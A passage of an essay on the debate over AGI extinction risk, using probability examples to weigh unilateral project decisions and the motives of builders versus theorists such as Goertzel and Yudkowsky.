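As a description this is largely right, and it may explain why builders keep asking for a better argument. Goertzel complained in 2012 that a member of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous case for the Scary Idea and never delivered it. Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote that the AI safety community still had no standard argument to respond to. They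 added that Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest to one but lacked the evidence needed to support its title. All three had previously studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, so they had moved from analysis to building, the reverse of Yudkowsky's change.

As a rule for AGI, the asymmetry is harder to defend. It works well when a failed project costs only its investors their money, but an AGI could harm people who never agreed to the attempt. Suppose that a project is in fact too dangerous, that 20 teams could each carry it out, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is

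1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Even if every team is honest and fairly careful, the project will probably still happen, because the decision falls to whichever team underestimates the danger most.

A rule that let any one of 20 analysts forbid a project would have the opposite fault. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would block it. The calculation supports some form of joint decision, but doesn't show which side should have to prove its case.

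### How much a motive should count

Someone's motive for making a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is wrong. Turing's theorem would be true whatever his reason for proving it. Legg's proof sketch about Friendly AI failed because its mathematics was flawed, not because he was keen to build an AGI. When people can check an argument for themselves, they can ignore who made it and why.

They often can't check a forecast or an expert's sense of what is feasible, and then motive matters. Suppose a neutral expert would call a guarantee impossible in 80% of the cases where it is impossible and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Someone who starts with even odds and hears this expert say "impossible" should become 80% confident. Now suppose that an eager builder would say the same thing in 95% of the cases where it is true and in 70% of the cases where it is false. The listener's confidence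 should then rise only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

If the same builder says instead that a guarantee is possible and that everyone should wait for it, the listener's probability that a guarantee is impossible should fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. The same statement from the neutral expert would lower it only to 20%. So people are right to pay special attention to a builder who asks for delay, or to a theorist who says the theory won't work in time.

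For similar reasons, agreement among ten builders, or among ten theorists, is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. Goertzel had a better argument when he noted that Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, neither of whom was trying to build an AGI, also rejected the Scary Idea.

It also helps to ask what would change someone's mind. Goertzel's view changed little in 15 years. As quoted by Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, he granted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but called the step from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". A stable opinion may be correct, but outsiders can trust it more if its holder has said in advance what would count against it. Yudkowsky did this to some extent when he said a series of gradually worsening AI disasters would have made him more hopeful. Goertzel's 2010 plan included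 the option of pausing AGI development, but he didn't say what an artificial toddler or a robot butler would have to do to make him pause.
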